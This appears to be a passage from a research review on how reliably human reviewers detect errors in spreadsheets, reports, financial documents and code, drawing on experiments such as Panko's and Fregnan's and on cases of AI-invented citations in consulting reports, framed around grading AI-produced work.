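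In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth falls sharply once public debt passes 90% of GDP, and governments cited the finding to justify austerity. Other researchers later obtained the spreadsheet behind it and found that its averaging formula left out five countries. They also disputed other parts of the method.

Thorne and Collins found that the damage an error caused depended more on how people used the spreadsheet than on the type of error. An error in a Pennsylvania county's spreadsheet led to the discovery of about $330,000 in unexpected revenue. An error in the ventilation design for an Edinburgh children's hospital went unnoticed for eight years and led to £16 million of remedial work. The cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com took seven months to notice that it had transferred A$10.5 million by mistake, because nobody had compared the payment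 with the intended refund.

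## What share of planted spreadsheet errors do reviewers find?

Field audits can't show what share of errors reviewers miss, so most evidence on detection rates comes from experiments with planted errors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) gives a pooled detection rate of 63% for eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants. Most participants in this research were students checking small spreadsheets, and the results vary a good deal with the errors researchers planted.

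### Galletta's two experiments

Dennis Galletta's team at the University of Pittsburgh first tested whether expertise helps people find spreadsheet errors. For *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993), the team asked 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students to check six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. On average, participants found about 55% of the errors, which the team considered simple and conspicuous.

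Accountants were better than the others at finding accounting errors. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but found no more formula errors. People with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the shortest time. According to *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), MBA students with more than 250 hours of spreadsheet development at work differed only in speed from those with little or none.

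The second experiment, *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), compared five ways of presenting a one-page spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The 113 MBA students who reviewed it found about half of the errors. Two groups worked on screen and two on paper. In each pair, one group could see the formulas and the other saw only the resulting numbers. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result.

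Students with a printout found more errors than students at a screen, but they also took longer, which may explain some of the advantage. *An experimental study of spreadsheet presentation and error detection* (1996), a conference paper on the experiment, called the on-screen versions "clearly inferior". Access to the formulas made no discernible difference, perhaps because students mostly judged whether the numbers looked right. The special printout didn't help students find more errors, but it seemed to reduce false alarms.

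Panko (1996) points out in *Hitting the Wall* that nobody in either experiment found every error. This isn't very surprising, because someone with a 50% chance of finding each of eight errors would find all eight about once in 256 attempts, so a group of 113 would probably include no perfect score.

### Panko's inspection experiment

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, borrowed a method from software development in which people read a program systematically to look for errors. Sixty undergraduates inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Panko tried to stop them from rushing.

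Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. Groups of three found 83%, entirely by pooling their members' lists. No group found an error that its members had not already found separately, and one left out an error that a member had found earlier. The gain from pooling was largest for the types of error that were hardest for individuals to find.

The students were also overconfident when they worked alone, and professionals may be overconfident too. *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users* (Purser and Chadwick, 2008) surveyed 12 professionals who used spreadsheets at work, and 83% believed that the spreadsheets they used were free of errors.

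### Experiments with experienced users

The best result for professionals comes from Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*. They planted 42 errors in a three-sheet workbook covering payroll, office expenses and five-year projections. Thirteen professionals, including eight accountants, corrected 72% of them in an average of 28 minutes, while 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58% in 36 minutes. The professionals had no time limit and the students had a 60-minute class, so most participants presumably stopped because they thought they had finished.

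Bishop and McDaid counted the errors people corrected, which understates how many they noticed. A grader would only need to notice an error. For example, one formula on the projections sheet took its value from the wrong cell of the expenses sheet. 38% of the professionals corrected it, and another 46% noticed it was wrong but replaced it with something else that was also wrong.

Other experienced users did much worse. Purser and Chadwick put seven errors in a simple spreadsheet for costing a wall, and their 12 professionals found 48% of them. The true rate was probably lower, because the researchers discarded responses that identified no errors. When they asked some of these respondents what had happened, the respondents usually said they had given up when they saw that the survey involved more than choosing from a set of options.

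The lowest rate here comes from Warren Anderson's 2004 master's thesis at Massey University. Anderson gave a spreadsheet with 15 planted errors to 65 people who had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years. They found 37% of the errors, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, a 2010 paper by Aurigemma and Panko.

| Experiment | Who looked | Planted errors | Share found |
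|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | 30 accountants, 30 MBA students | Up to 12 on six sheets | 55% |
| Galletta and colleagues, 1996 | 113 MBA students | 8 on one page | About 50% |
| Panko, 1999 | 60 undergraduates, working alone | 8 | 63% |
| Anderson, 2004 | 65 experienced users | 15 | 37% |
| Purser and Chadwick | 12 professionals | 7 | 48% |
| Bishop and McDaid | 13 professionals | 42 on three sheets | 72% corrected |
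| Bishop and McDaid | 34 students | 42 on three sheets | 58% corrected |

The pooled 63% is therefore a rough middle value. Panko later reported an average of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. If eight results averaged 63%, adding one as low as Anderson's would be enough to lower the average to 60%. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), an earlier summary, put the usual range for individuals at 50% to 60%.

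Even at the pooled rate of 63%, reviewers would miss at least one error in most packages. If a reviewer had a 63% chance of finding each of the three errors in the purchase package, independently of the others, the chance of finding all three would be 0.63<sup>3</sup>, or 25%.

### Which errors do reviewers miss most?

Anderson's experiment gives the most detailed breakdown. Two errors in formulas that count cells are left out of this table:

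| Planted error | Share of users who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| Formula uses the wrong range | 57% |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% |
| Formula does its operations in the wrong order | 57% |
| Formula contains 25 instead of C25 | 55% |
| Formula covers only part of a range | 52% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
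| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Formula sums values it should not | 17% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Error in a lookup formula | 6% |
| Year-2000 date problem | 2% |

Users did best when they could compare a formula with the cells around it. About half of them found the partial-range error, which is the one most like the total that leaves out row 17 in the purchase package. They did worst with errors that look normal on the sheet or require knowledge of a particular function. A number stored as text, for example, can look like any other number. The two counting errors had detection rates of 8% and 51%, so errors in the same function can differ greatly in difficulty.

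Researchers often sort spreadsheet errors into three types. Mechanical errors are slips, such as a mistyped number. Logic errors are wrong formulas or methods, and omission errors leave out something the spreadsheet needs. Panko considers omissions especially dangerous because research on human error shows that people seldom detect them. Users in Anderson's study found the missing variable more often than any other error, which seems to contradict this, but they still had a formula to read. When a whole cost line is missing, there is no cell to inspect, and a reviewer has to know that the cost should be there.

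Bishop and McDaid used different categories. Their professionals corrected 85% of the rule violations, 79% of the formula errors, 68% of the data-entry errors and 17% of the clerical errors, such as misspellings. The high rate for rule violations doesn't carry over to the tax deduction in the purchase package, because participants had an instruction page that listed the rules, for example that only employees with certain codes could receive overtime pay. The investor's reviewer gets no page explaining which buildings qualify for the deduction.

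The instructions probably explain the low rate for clerical errors, since reviewers seem to pass over errors that they don't consider part of the job. Most of the professionals thought spelling was irrelevant, and the students corrected only 11% of these errors. Bishop and McDaid adapted their workbook from an experiment by Howe and Simkin, who told 228 students that the spreadsheet might contain spelling mistakes. Those students found 66% of the clerical errors and 67% of all errors.

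Reviewers may also overlook qualitative errors, such as hard-coded numbers. The professionals in Purser and Chadwick's study found only 28% of the qualitative errors, compared with 63% of the quantitative ones.

### Where reviewers look

In *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008), Bishop and McDaid used a workbook that recorded every cell participants selected. They counted a cell as inspected if a participant edited it or selected it for more than 0.3 seconds. Participants inspected formulas more than data, and totals more than other formulas. In a row or column of similar formulas, they tended to check the first few cells and then skip many of the rest, though professionals did this less than students.

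People who inspected more cells also corrected more errors. The share of cells inspected accounted for about 62% of the variation in scores, or about 50% without the two lowest scorers. This doesn't prove that inspecting more cells raised the scores, because careful people may both inspect more cells and think harder about each one.

Reviewers can also miss an error in a cell they have selected. One formula flagged overspending above $7,000, although a note on the sheet gave the limit as $70,000. Nearly all the professionals visited the cell twice, but only 38% corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they did not examine it closely. The professionals who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds on the first visit and 12 on the second.

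### Are planted errors easier to find than real ones?

Planted errors may differ from the ones people make by accident. Software engineers have found that people tend to plant errors that are simple to define, and that accidental errors are hard to imitate on purpose. In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko advises researchers to avoid planted errors and instead use spreadsheets that people built in experiments.

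Aurigemma and Panko did this in their 2010 study. They used 44 spreadsheets in which business students had projected two years of income for a maker of microwave slow cookers. The task had only one correct solution, so the researchers could identify the errors by comparing each spreadsheet with it. They counted 97. Other students then inspected one spreadsheet each, knowing only that it might or might not contain errors, and found 54 of the 97, or 56%. (The paper gives the number of inspectors as 44 in one place and 33 in another.)

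Five students ran two checking programs, Excel's built-in error checker and a commercial tool called Spreadsheet Professional, on all 44 spreadsheets. The students already knew where the errors were and judged whether each program had flagged them in a way that would help an inspector, even slightly. With 97 errors, two programs and five students, there were 970 chances to record a helpful flag. The students recorded five, or about 0.5%, all from the same student.

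Checking programs had done far better on planted errors. In 2001, Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a company's spreadsheet and tested several tools, which scored between 27% and 84%. Anderson's 11 tools averaged 27%. Many of the planted errors were the kind these tools check for, such as a number stored as text, but 84% of the natural errors were planning errors, where the spreadsheet's author had the wrong formula or number in mind before typing it. The resulting cell may look consistent with its neighbours, so a program has nothing to flag.

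The difference is much smaller for people. Reviewers found 56% of natural errors and a pooled 60% or 63% of planted ones, so there is no good evidence that planted errors are easier for people to find on average. But these figures come from different people and different spreadsheets, and the average depends on the mix of errors. The inspectors found 69% of the execution errors, where the author planned the right entry but typed it wrongly, and 48% of the planning errors. The study had only 16 execution errors, so chance could explain part of the gap.

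If the gap is real, a researcher who plants mainly typing slips will overestimate how well reviewers find errors of reasoning. The strongest AI agents in MBABench-2.0 mostly failed by misreading instructions or using poor judgement, which are both planning errors in this sense. For workbooks like theirs, 48% is probably a better starting estimate than 63%.

People are even worse at finding their own errors. In Panko's 1996 experiment, students built a spreadsheet to price a wall and were then taught for 20 minutes how to check it. Of the 19 students who rechecked a wrong model, only three corrected it. None of the students with a correct model changed anything. The most common error was forgetting that each crew had two workers. Someone who overlooks this once may well do so again, which is one reason to have another person review the work.

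### Would expert graders do better?

Expert graders have some advantages over the students in these experiments. Bishop and McDaid's professionals found more errors than their students, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 on one test and about 0.001 on another). The professionals' lead was clear for formula errors and rule violations, but not for data-entry or clerical errors. However, there were only 13 professionals, all volunteers, and Panko recommends at least 30 people per group. Anderson's larger sample of 65 experienced users found 37% of the errors, which suggests that years of spreadsheet use don't necessarily make someone a good checker.

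Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of spreadsheets, as it did for Galletta's accountants. Experiments often don't measure this advantage. Purser and Chadwick, for instance, excluded errors that required specialist knowledge to avoid favoring any participant. An accountant who grades an AI-built tax workbook could therefore find a larger share of accounting errors than the pooled figure.

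Training and practice could also help reviewers find more errors. Powell and colleagues note in their literature review that most experimenters gave participants no instruction in how to look for errors. They also describe a study by Teo and Lee-Partridge in which people improved with practice, especially at finding logic and omission errors. Graders who have compared dozens of deliverables might improve in the same way, although they rarely learn which errors they missed. Paid graders also have more reason to persist than people who open a web survey.

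Most other differences should make graders find a smaller share of the errors. Participants in the experiments only had to look for errors, and usually knew there were some to find, whereas graders in GDPval had to choose the better deliverable. Aurigemma and Panko's inspectors still found 56% of the errors when they weren't sure there were any, but they had nothing else to judge in the spreadsheet. Graders also usually open files on a screen, where Galletta's students did worse than on paper.

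The size of the package is probably a greater handicap. The experiments used a single page or a few small sheets, which people could check almost completely. Suppose the 1,000 formula cells in the purchase package are copies of 100 different formulas. If a reviewer spent 26 seconds on each formula, as the successful professionals did on the spending limit, checking all 100 once would take 43 minutes. In a one-hour review, that would leave 17 minutes for the report and the deck, and no time for a second deliverable.

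A reasonable estimate is that an expert told to look for errors in one small workbook will find 50% to 70% of them. A grader comparing whole packages would probably find a smaller share, but none of these experiments measured the difference. The experiments also gave participants nearly everything they needed in the spreadsheet or on an instruction page. In the purchase package, by contrast, a reviewer could check every formula and still accept the invented $4.2 billion market figure.

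## How well do readers catch wrong figures, invented sources and misapplied rules?

Readers find most spelling slips, but they often miss errors that they can recognise only by thinking about what the text means. The clearest evidence comes from proofreading experiments in which volunteers read ordinary prose. A few newer studies used financial documents or AI-written judgements. For invented sources, the main evidence is a handful of consulting firms' reports in which nobody noticed the invented sources until after publication.

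### Spelling slips and errors of meaning

In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) gave passages of about 350 words to 24 people aged 18 to 24 and 24 people aged 64 to 79. Each passage contained 24 planted errors: eight misspellings, eight grammar errors and eight errors of meaning. One error of meaning was the claim that ice slides down a mountain partly because of "snow that is never building up". Participants had seven minutes per passage to find and correct the errors.

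Readers corrected 76% of the misspellings, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning. A misspelling is visible within a single word, but noticing an error of meaning takes more attention because a reader has to connect several words and ask whether they make sense together. Shafto cites earlier research in which background noise made it harder to find errors that depend on context but had no effect on finding misspellings.

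In half of the passages, Shafto printed the errors in bold italics, so participants only had to correct them. They corrected 83% of these errors, compared with 59% of those in the other passages, so people could often fix an error once they knew where it was. Marking the errors helped most with errors of meaning, where the correction rate rose by 37 percentage points.

The younger group corrected 66% of the unmarked errors and the older group 53%. The two groups did about equally well on spelling, so the gap came from grammar and meaning. Most professional reviewers would fall between the two groups in age.

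Other conditions also favored the participants. They knew that the passages contained errors, which appeared about once every 15 words, and they had enough time to read as slowly as 50 words a minute. At that pace, a 40-page report with 350 words on each page would take four hours and 40 minutes to read.

### Reading for sense

A reviewer who is trying to understand a report may overlook errors that the same person would find when looking for them. Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, ran three experiments with psychology students that bear on this. The text was a 14-page biography of the former US vice president Al Gore, adapted from Wikipedia, with 40 misspellings, ten missing words and ten repeated words. The researchers used the same text each time but changed the instructions:

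| Instructions | Misspellings found | Missing words found | Repeated words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and understand the text | 83% | 52% | 48% |
| Put finding errors first | 84% | 57% | 54% |
| Read for understanding, and circle any errors you notice | 71% | 34% | 31% |

The students in the first experiment answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly but overlooked about half of the missing words. (Harris and Perfetti had excluded seven students who got more than one of the four questions wrong.) Readers presumably fill in a missing word from the context. A reviewer can therefore discuss a report intelligently without having checked it.

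The instructions in the third experiment are closest to the task of a GDPval grader, who doesn't have to list errors. The drop in that experiment may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers left out the 14 of 63 students who circled nothing. Some of these students may have noticed errors without marking them.

In experiments designed mainly to study how readers process words, Harris and Perfetti found that students missed more misspellings in words that were easy to predict, such as "system" after "solar". In the first experiment, students found about 80% of the misspellings in predictable words and 86% in less predictable ones. The researchers suggest that people recognise an expected word faster and look at it less closely. The gap is small and concerns only spelling, so it is weak evidence about figures, but readers may also check a number less closely when it is near what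 they expected.

Research is mixed on the common claim that people can't see errors in a text they know well. *Proofreading familiar text* describes an experiment in which people found errors faster and more accurately in familiar passages than in unfamiliar ones. Harris and Perfetti cite another study that found the opposite. That study tested people on separate sentences instead of whole essays, which its authors thought might explain the difference.

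How a reader became familiar with a text may also affect how well they find its errors. Harris and Perfetti describe other research in which familiarity helped people find misspellings in a passage they had typed earlier, but not in an essay they had composed. This is consistent with Panko's finding that students rarely corrected errors in spreadsheets they had built. These findings don't show whether graders get better or worse at finding errors when they return to a GDPval task, since they already know the request and the reference files but have not seen the new deliverable.

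In both Shafto's study and the first Gore experiment, people with larger vocabularies found more errors. Knowledge of the subject may similarly help reviewers of professional documents, but neither study tested this.

### Wrong figures and rules in financial documents

FinED-Bench, a collection of financial documents with planted errors, comes closer to the report in the purchase package. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, built it mainly to test AI models. It contains 973 documents, most of them Chinese, including stock research reports, contracts and bond prospectuses. Finance experts supplied examples of common errors, an AI model wrote similar ones into the documents, and five experts checked the results. The researchers also had human readers review 100 of the documents:

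| Type of error | Example | Share found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A date of April 31 | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | A contract that names the wrong law for medical insurance | 45% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning | Growth of 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in a table | 44% | 85% |

The readers were two second-year university finance students, so their results are not a baseline for experts. Experienced analysts would probably find more of the errors that require financial knowledge. He and colleagues don't report how long the students spent or whether they had a time limit.

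The comparison between types of error may also be based on few errors. With an average of 4.2 errors per document, 100 documents should contain about 420. But the published detection rates exactly match 20 of 33, 17 of 38 and 11 of 25 errors, and the precision figures are consistent with 20, 17 and 11 errors found. If these were the actual counts, chance alone could explain why the students did better on general errors.

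The scoring may have made the students look slightly worse than they were. An AI model got credit only if it marked the right sentence and named the right type of error. If He and colleagues applied this rule to the students, a student who noticed an error but put it in the wrong category got no credit.

Even so, the students missed 39% of the errors that the researchers defined as detectable without financial training. They raised few false alarms, as about five of every six passages they marked contained a real error.

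Readers can find some of the reasoning errors with simple arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, a document puts annual demand for artificial hip joints at 285,995 units and lists three types, at 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042 units. These add up to only 276,609, because the last figure should be 10,428. None of the four numbers looks wrong alone, so a reader has to add up the three types to find the error.

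Other reasoning errors are contradictions between distant parts of a document. To create these, the researchers combined paragraphs that were far apart, such as the first and the last, then asked the AI model to write an error into them. Checking a slide deck against the report it summarises is similar work, but the two numbers are in different files. The 44% could therefore be too high for contradictions between a deck and a report. FinED-Bench doesn't test this directly, because it converts every document to plain text and has no slide decks.

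FinED-Bench also leaves out the errors that are hardest to check. The experts deleted any planted error that a reader could not detect from the document alone. The researchers excluded balance sheets and income statements because verifying them often requires a lot of historical data. The invented $4.2 billion market in the purchase package would not have qualified, since nothing else in the report contradicts it.

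The tax deduction in the purchase package is also harder to catch than some of the benchmark's financial knowledge errors, because the name of the tax rule gives no clue that it is wrong. In the medical insurance example, the contract refers to regulations on government investment, and a reader may notice that their title has nothing to do with insurance.

Having the rules at hand probably helps. The professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study had them and corrected 85% of the rule violations in a spreadsheet, compared with 45% for the students here. But the readers and the errors were too different to attribute the whole gap to having the rules.

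To see whether the benchmark was realistic, He and colleagues compared it with 50 real financial documents. These contained 187 errors, an average of 3.7 per document, and more than half were general errors such as impossible dates and missing values. At their detection rates for each type of error, the students would find about 53% of the errors in this mix. An AI-written report probably has fewer impossible dates and more errors of knowledge and reasoning. If it had only knowledge and reasoning errors, the students would find about 44% of them.

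Errors are less common in some other professional documents. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found 117 errors in 800 consecutive hospital reports, and omissions were the most common type. The researchers planted errors more densely in their tests with human readers so that they could compare readers without needing thousands of reports. Most planted-error experiments do the same, so their participants see errors far more often than reviewers do at work.

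### Experts who check an AI's judgement

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI system that scores teaching videos, which are a different kind of material from reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. The researchers asked 12 people from universities in Taiwan, all with teaching experience, to rate 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing.

The experts first rated each video without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that any had been altered. After discarding ambiguous cases, the researchers had 26 planted errors to analyse.

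The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They caught larger errors more often, with 29% caught when the score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. On the 1 to 5 scale, a four-point error turns a 1 into a 5 or a 5 into a 1, yet the experts agreed with the score or were neutral in 45% of these cases.

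Some of the apparent misses may have been differences of opinion, because a wrong score is less clear-cut than a wrong total and the experts' first ratings agreed only moderately with one another. The researchers limited this problem by excluding planted errors where the experts had no clear consensus.

The experts rarely changed their own ratings, doing so in 21% of the cases with a planted score and 17% of those with a correct one. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their rating. But an expert who rejects a wrong AI score usually has no reason to change a rating made before seeing it. When experts did revise a rating after seeing a planted score, only 17% of the revisions moved towards that score.

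Judging first may have protected the experts from the AI's errors, but the study could not test this because it had no group that saw the AI's scores from the start. GDPval's grading procedure has no equivalent step.

One of the videos also contained an error that nobody had planted. The video showed cells copying their DNA during the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the error.

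This case shows a limit to adding more reviewers. Pooling lists helped Panko's groups of three, but it would not have revealed the mistake about DNA, because none of the 12 experts had noticed it. Similarly, a second or third financial reviewer is unlikely to catch the tax deduction in the purchase package if none of them knows which buildings qualify.

### Invented sources in published reports

None of these experiments measured how often reviewers catch invented sources, but several published reports show that such sources can get past a large firm. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes two cases from the consulting firm Deloitte.

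The larger report was about health-care staffing in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. It had 526 pages, cost nearly $1.6 million and came out in May 2025. Six months later, the *Independent*, a news outlet that covers the province, found that it cited academic papers that did not exist. Some of the false citations named real researchers, including people who said they had never worked together. The *Independent* also found that the report based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on made-up papers.

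Deloitte Canada said it stood behind its recommendations and was making "a small number of citation corrections". It said it had used AI to support some of the research citations but not to write the report.

The other report was a 237-page study of Australia's welfare system, published in July 2025, for which the Australian government paid $290,000. A researcher noticed references to papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used an AI model, and refunded part of the fee. The company said the corrections did not affect the study's findings or recommendations.

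KPMG has had the same problem as Deloitte. It withdrew a report on the benefits of AI that appeared to contain numerous hallucinations, which are false statements or sources that an AI model has made up (The Irish Times, *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*, 2026).

In both Deloitte cases, people outside the firm found the errors, and some of them had knowledge that an ordinary reviewer would lack. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, told the *Independent* that a paper listed under her name did not exist. She had worked with only three of the six other named authors. A reviewer who recognised some of the names might have trusted the citation more.

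A reviewer could still have caught many of these citations by looking them up. One false citation in the Canadian report named a real journal, the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy*, but searches of the journal's database did not find the paper. However, a reviewer has to check every source this way, and each search takes time. In the purchase package, a reviewer who opens ten of the 60 sources at random has a one-in-six chance of opening the invented one.

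The Deloitte statements that Paoli quotes don't describe how the firm reviewed either report before publication. Its reviewers may have looked up some sources and missed the false ones, or looked up none. The 44% and 45% detection rates from the experiments apply only when someone has looked, so they can't be compared directly with these cases. The cases do show that a firm's name, a high fee and a long list of references don't prove that anyone opened the sources.

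The number of scandals also can't provide a detection rate. Suppose that in one year consultants produce 100 draft reports with invented sources. Their reviewers catch 90, and outsiders expose three of the ten that the firms publish. Now suppose that there are only 12 such drafts, reviewers catch three, and outsiders expose three of the nine published. The public hears of three failures in both cases, but reviewers caught 90% of the faulty drafts in the first and only 25% in the second.

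## What does code review show about checking many files?

Software developers routinely check work that covers several files, and since the 1970s researchers have tested how well they do it. In the best-documented experiments, professionals working alone found roughly half of the faults in small programs. File order also matters, since reviewers found one planted fault much less often when its file came last.

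### From formal inspection to pull requests

Formal inspection, which Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, has three main steps. Each reviewer first reads the code alone and notes anything that looks wrong. The reviewers then meet to decide which of these issues are real defects, and sometimes find more as they talk. Finally, the author repairs the defects. Fagan thought four people made a good-sized team, with a moderator, the author and two inspectors (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999, *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*).

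Most reviews today are lighter and have no meeting. A developer submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that often covers several files. A colleague reads the changes on screen, comments on particular lines, and either approves the request or asks for corrections. GitHub and similar tools list the files alphabetically. People who grade AI deliverables work in much the same way, alone and on screen.

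### What share of the faults do reviewers find?

*A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978) compared seven methods of finding errors in one small program, with 59 experienced professionals taking part. Inspection worked about as well as methods that involved running the program. Pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings did best. Individual results varied enormously.

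In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) asked 32 professional programmers from NASA and a contractor to check three programs of 147 to 365 lines, using a different technique for each. One technique was code reading, in which people work out what each part of a program does and compare it with a written specification. The other two involved running the program. The programs contained 28 faults in total, at least 19 of which the original programmers had made by accident.

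The professionals found 50% of the faults on average but believed they had found 75%. The differences between techniques imply that they found about 60% of the faults when they read the code and 44% when they ran it. The most expert group found an average of 5.0 faults per program, compared with 3.9 for the least expert.

Across the professionals and 42 students who took part in earlier rounds, code readers found 71% of the calculation faults but only 47% of the interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. A slide deck that misuses a figure from the workbook has a similar fault, because each part can look fine alone. Code readers found omissions about as often as other faults, roughly 55% of the time, but they had a specification that described what the program should do, which makes missing parts much easier to notice.

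### Why do published rates range so widely?

In *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner (2006) collected published results on the share of defects that inspections find. They ranged from 8.5% to 92.7%, with a mean of 34% and a median of 30%. At least half of the results were therefore well below the range of 50% to 90% that Laitenberger and colleagues repeat as a common claim. Wagner's averages are rough, because they give single experiments and averages from larger studies equal weight, but they suggest that finding 90% of defects is exceptional.

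The results also come from different kinds of review. For Wagner, inspection included any reading of a document to find defects, whether in code, a design or a list of requirements. A rate for one person reading alone is not comparable with a rate for a team that has pooled its findings and held a meeting.

Detection rates from real projects tend to be too high, like rates based on audits, because they can count only the missed defects that turn up later in testing and use. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1994) also note in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* that most articles on inspection are case studies of its successful use.

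The definition of a defect matters as much in code review as it does for spreadsheets. In the early data from a commercial project, Porter and colleagues classified only 25% of the issues recorded at inspection meetings as true defects. Another 57% led to changes that only improved readability or enforced coding standards, and the remaining 18% led to no change. A company that counted every issue that led to a change would report more than three times as many defects as one that counted only true defects.

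### Reading speed and session length

Wagner says inspection experts usually recommend reading about one 300-word page an hour. At that speed, the 40-page report in the purchase package would take at least a full working week. The advice may be too cautious for ordinary prose, and Wagner says the effect of reading faster or slower is not well understood.

In practice, people read code faster than this. In the studies Wagner collected, individual preparation took an average of 6.5 staff-hours per 1,000 lines, or about 154 lines per staff-hour. If two reviewers split those hours equally and both read all the code, each read about 308 lines an hour. Basili and Selby's professionals were slower, at about 85 lines an hour across the three techniques.

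Their sessions lasted 2.75 hours on average and ranged from 30 minutes to more than seven hours. Across all participants, those who took longer did not find more faults. Participants chose how long to spend, so this doesn't prove that extra time is useless. More experienced people tended to finish sooner, so a long session may mean that someone was struggling. To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to assign people to sessions of different lengths.

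### One, two or four reviewers

Porter's team at the University of Maryland and AT&T did assign the number of reviewers at random, on a commercial project to build a compiler. The project held 88 code inspections over 18 months, each with one, two or four reviewers. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this and related experiments, reports that single reviewers found fewer defects per 1,000 lines than pairs did, but teams of four found about as many as pairs. The total number of defects was unknown, so these results don't show what share of them reviewers caught.

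How the team organised an inspection, including the number of reviewers, explained about 2% of the variation in defects found. The code, its author and the particular reviewers explained about 50%. Choosing a good reviewer may therefore matter more than adding a third or fourth.

It is less clear how much the meeting adds. Porter and colleagues found in their early data that reviewers first noticed 33% of the true defects during the meeting, but they cite an earlier industrial study that put this share at about 5%. In Panko's spreadsheet experiment, groups found no new errors when they met. In later experiments described in the 2010 slides, reviewers who did a second round of individual reading found more defects than those who met, but also raised more false alarms.

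GDPval's three graders gave separate verdicts without pooling their findings, so a wrong total that only one of them noticed would not affect the other two verdicts.

### Does a file's position in the list matter?

The best evidence on file order comes from Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files of 44 to 63 lines each, as they normally would. The researchers had planted one fault in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. They did not tell participants that there were faults.

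One fault was a missed boundary case. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a 10% discount, but the code tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. This is almost the same mistake as the one in the commission formula that excluded sales of exactly $1,500. The other fault was a missing "break", the instruction that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program applied the British shipping rate and then doubled the price by applying the default rate as well.

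| Planted fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missed boundary case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both faults combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

People were 25 percentage points less likely to find the boundary fault when its file came last. Their odds of finding it (the number who found it divided by the number who didn't) were 64% lower. They also found the missing "break" less often when its file came last, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.346). One experiment with two faults can't establish how large the effect is in general.

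Participants found 48% of the faults overall. Only 26 of the 106 participants found both faults, and 30 found neither. These figures may overstate how well ordinary reviewers do, because Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review.

Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They may have been tired by the last file or wanted to finish. Most were unaware of any effect, with 73% saying that the boundary fault's position had not influenced whether they found it.

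Data from real projects fit this pattern, though less conclusively. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests and found that later files received fewer comments, even after they allowed for the number of changed lines and whether a file was a test. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests with more than one file and found that each additional file lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that effect is constant, a file's odds of receiving a comment in a 15-file request are only about 40% of its odds in a five-file request.

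Rahman and colleagues also looked for bugs that had escaped review. They labelled 56.7% of files in first position as having such a bug, compared with 61.5% of files in 30th position. The gap is small, and it may partly reflect the size of the request, since only requests with at least 30 files have a 30th position. The labels are imprecise because a file counted as buggy if its next change was part of a bug fix, whether or not the reviewer could have seen the problem.

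### Do people review AI-written code less well?

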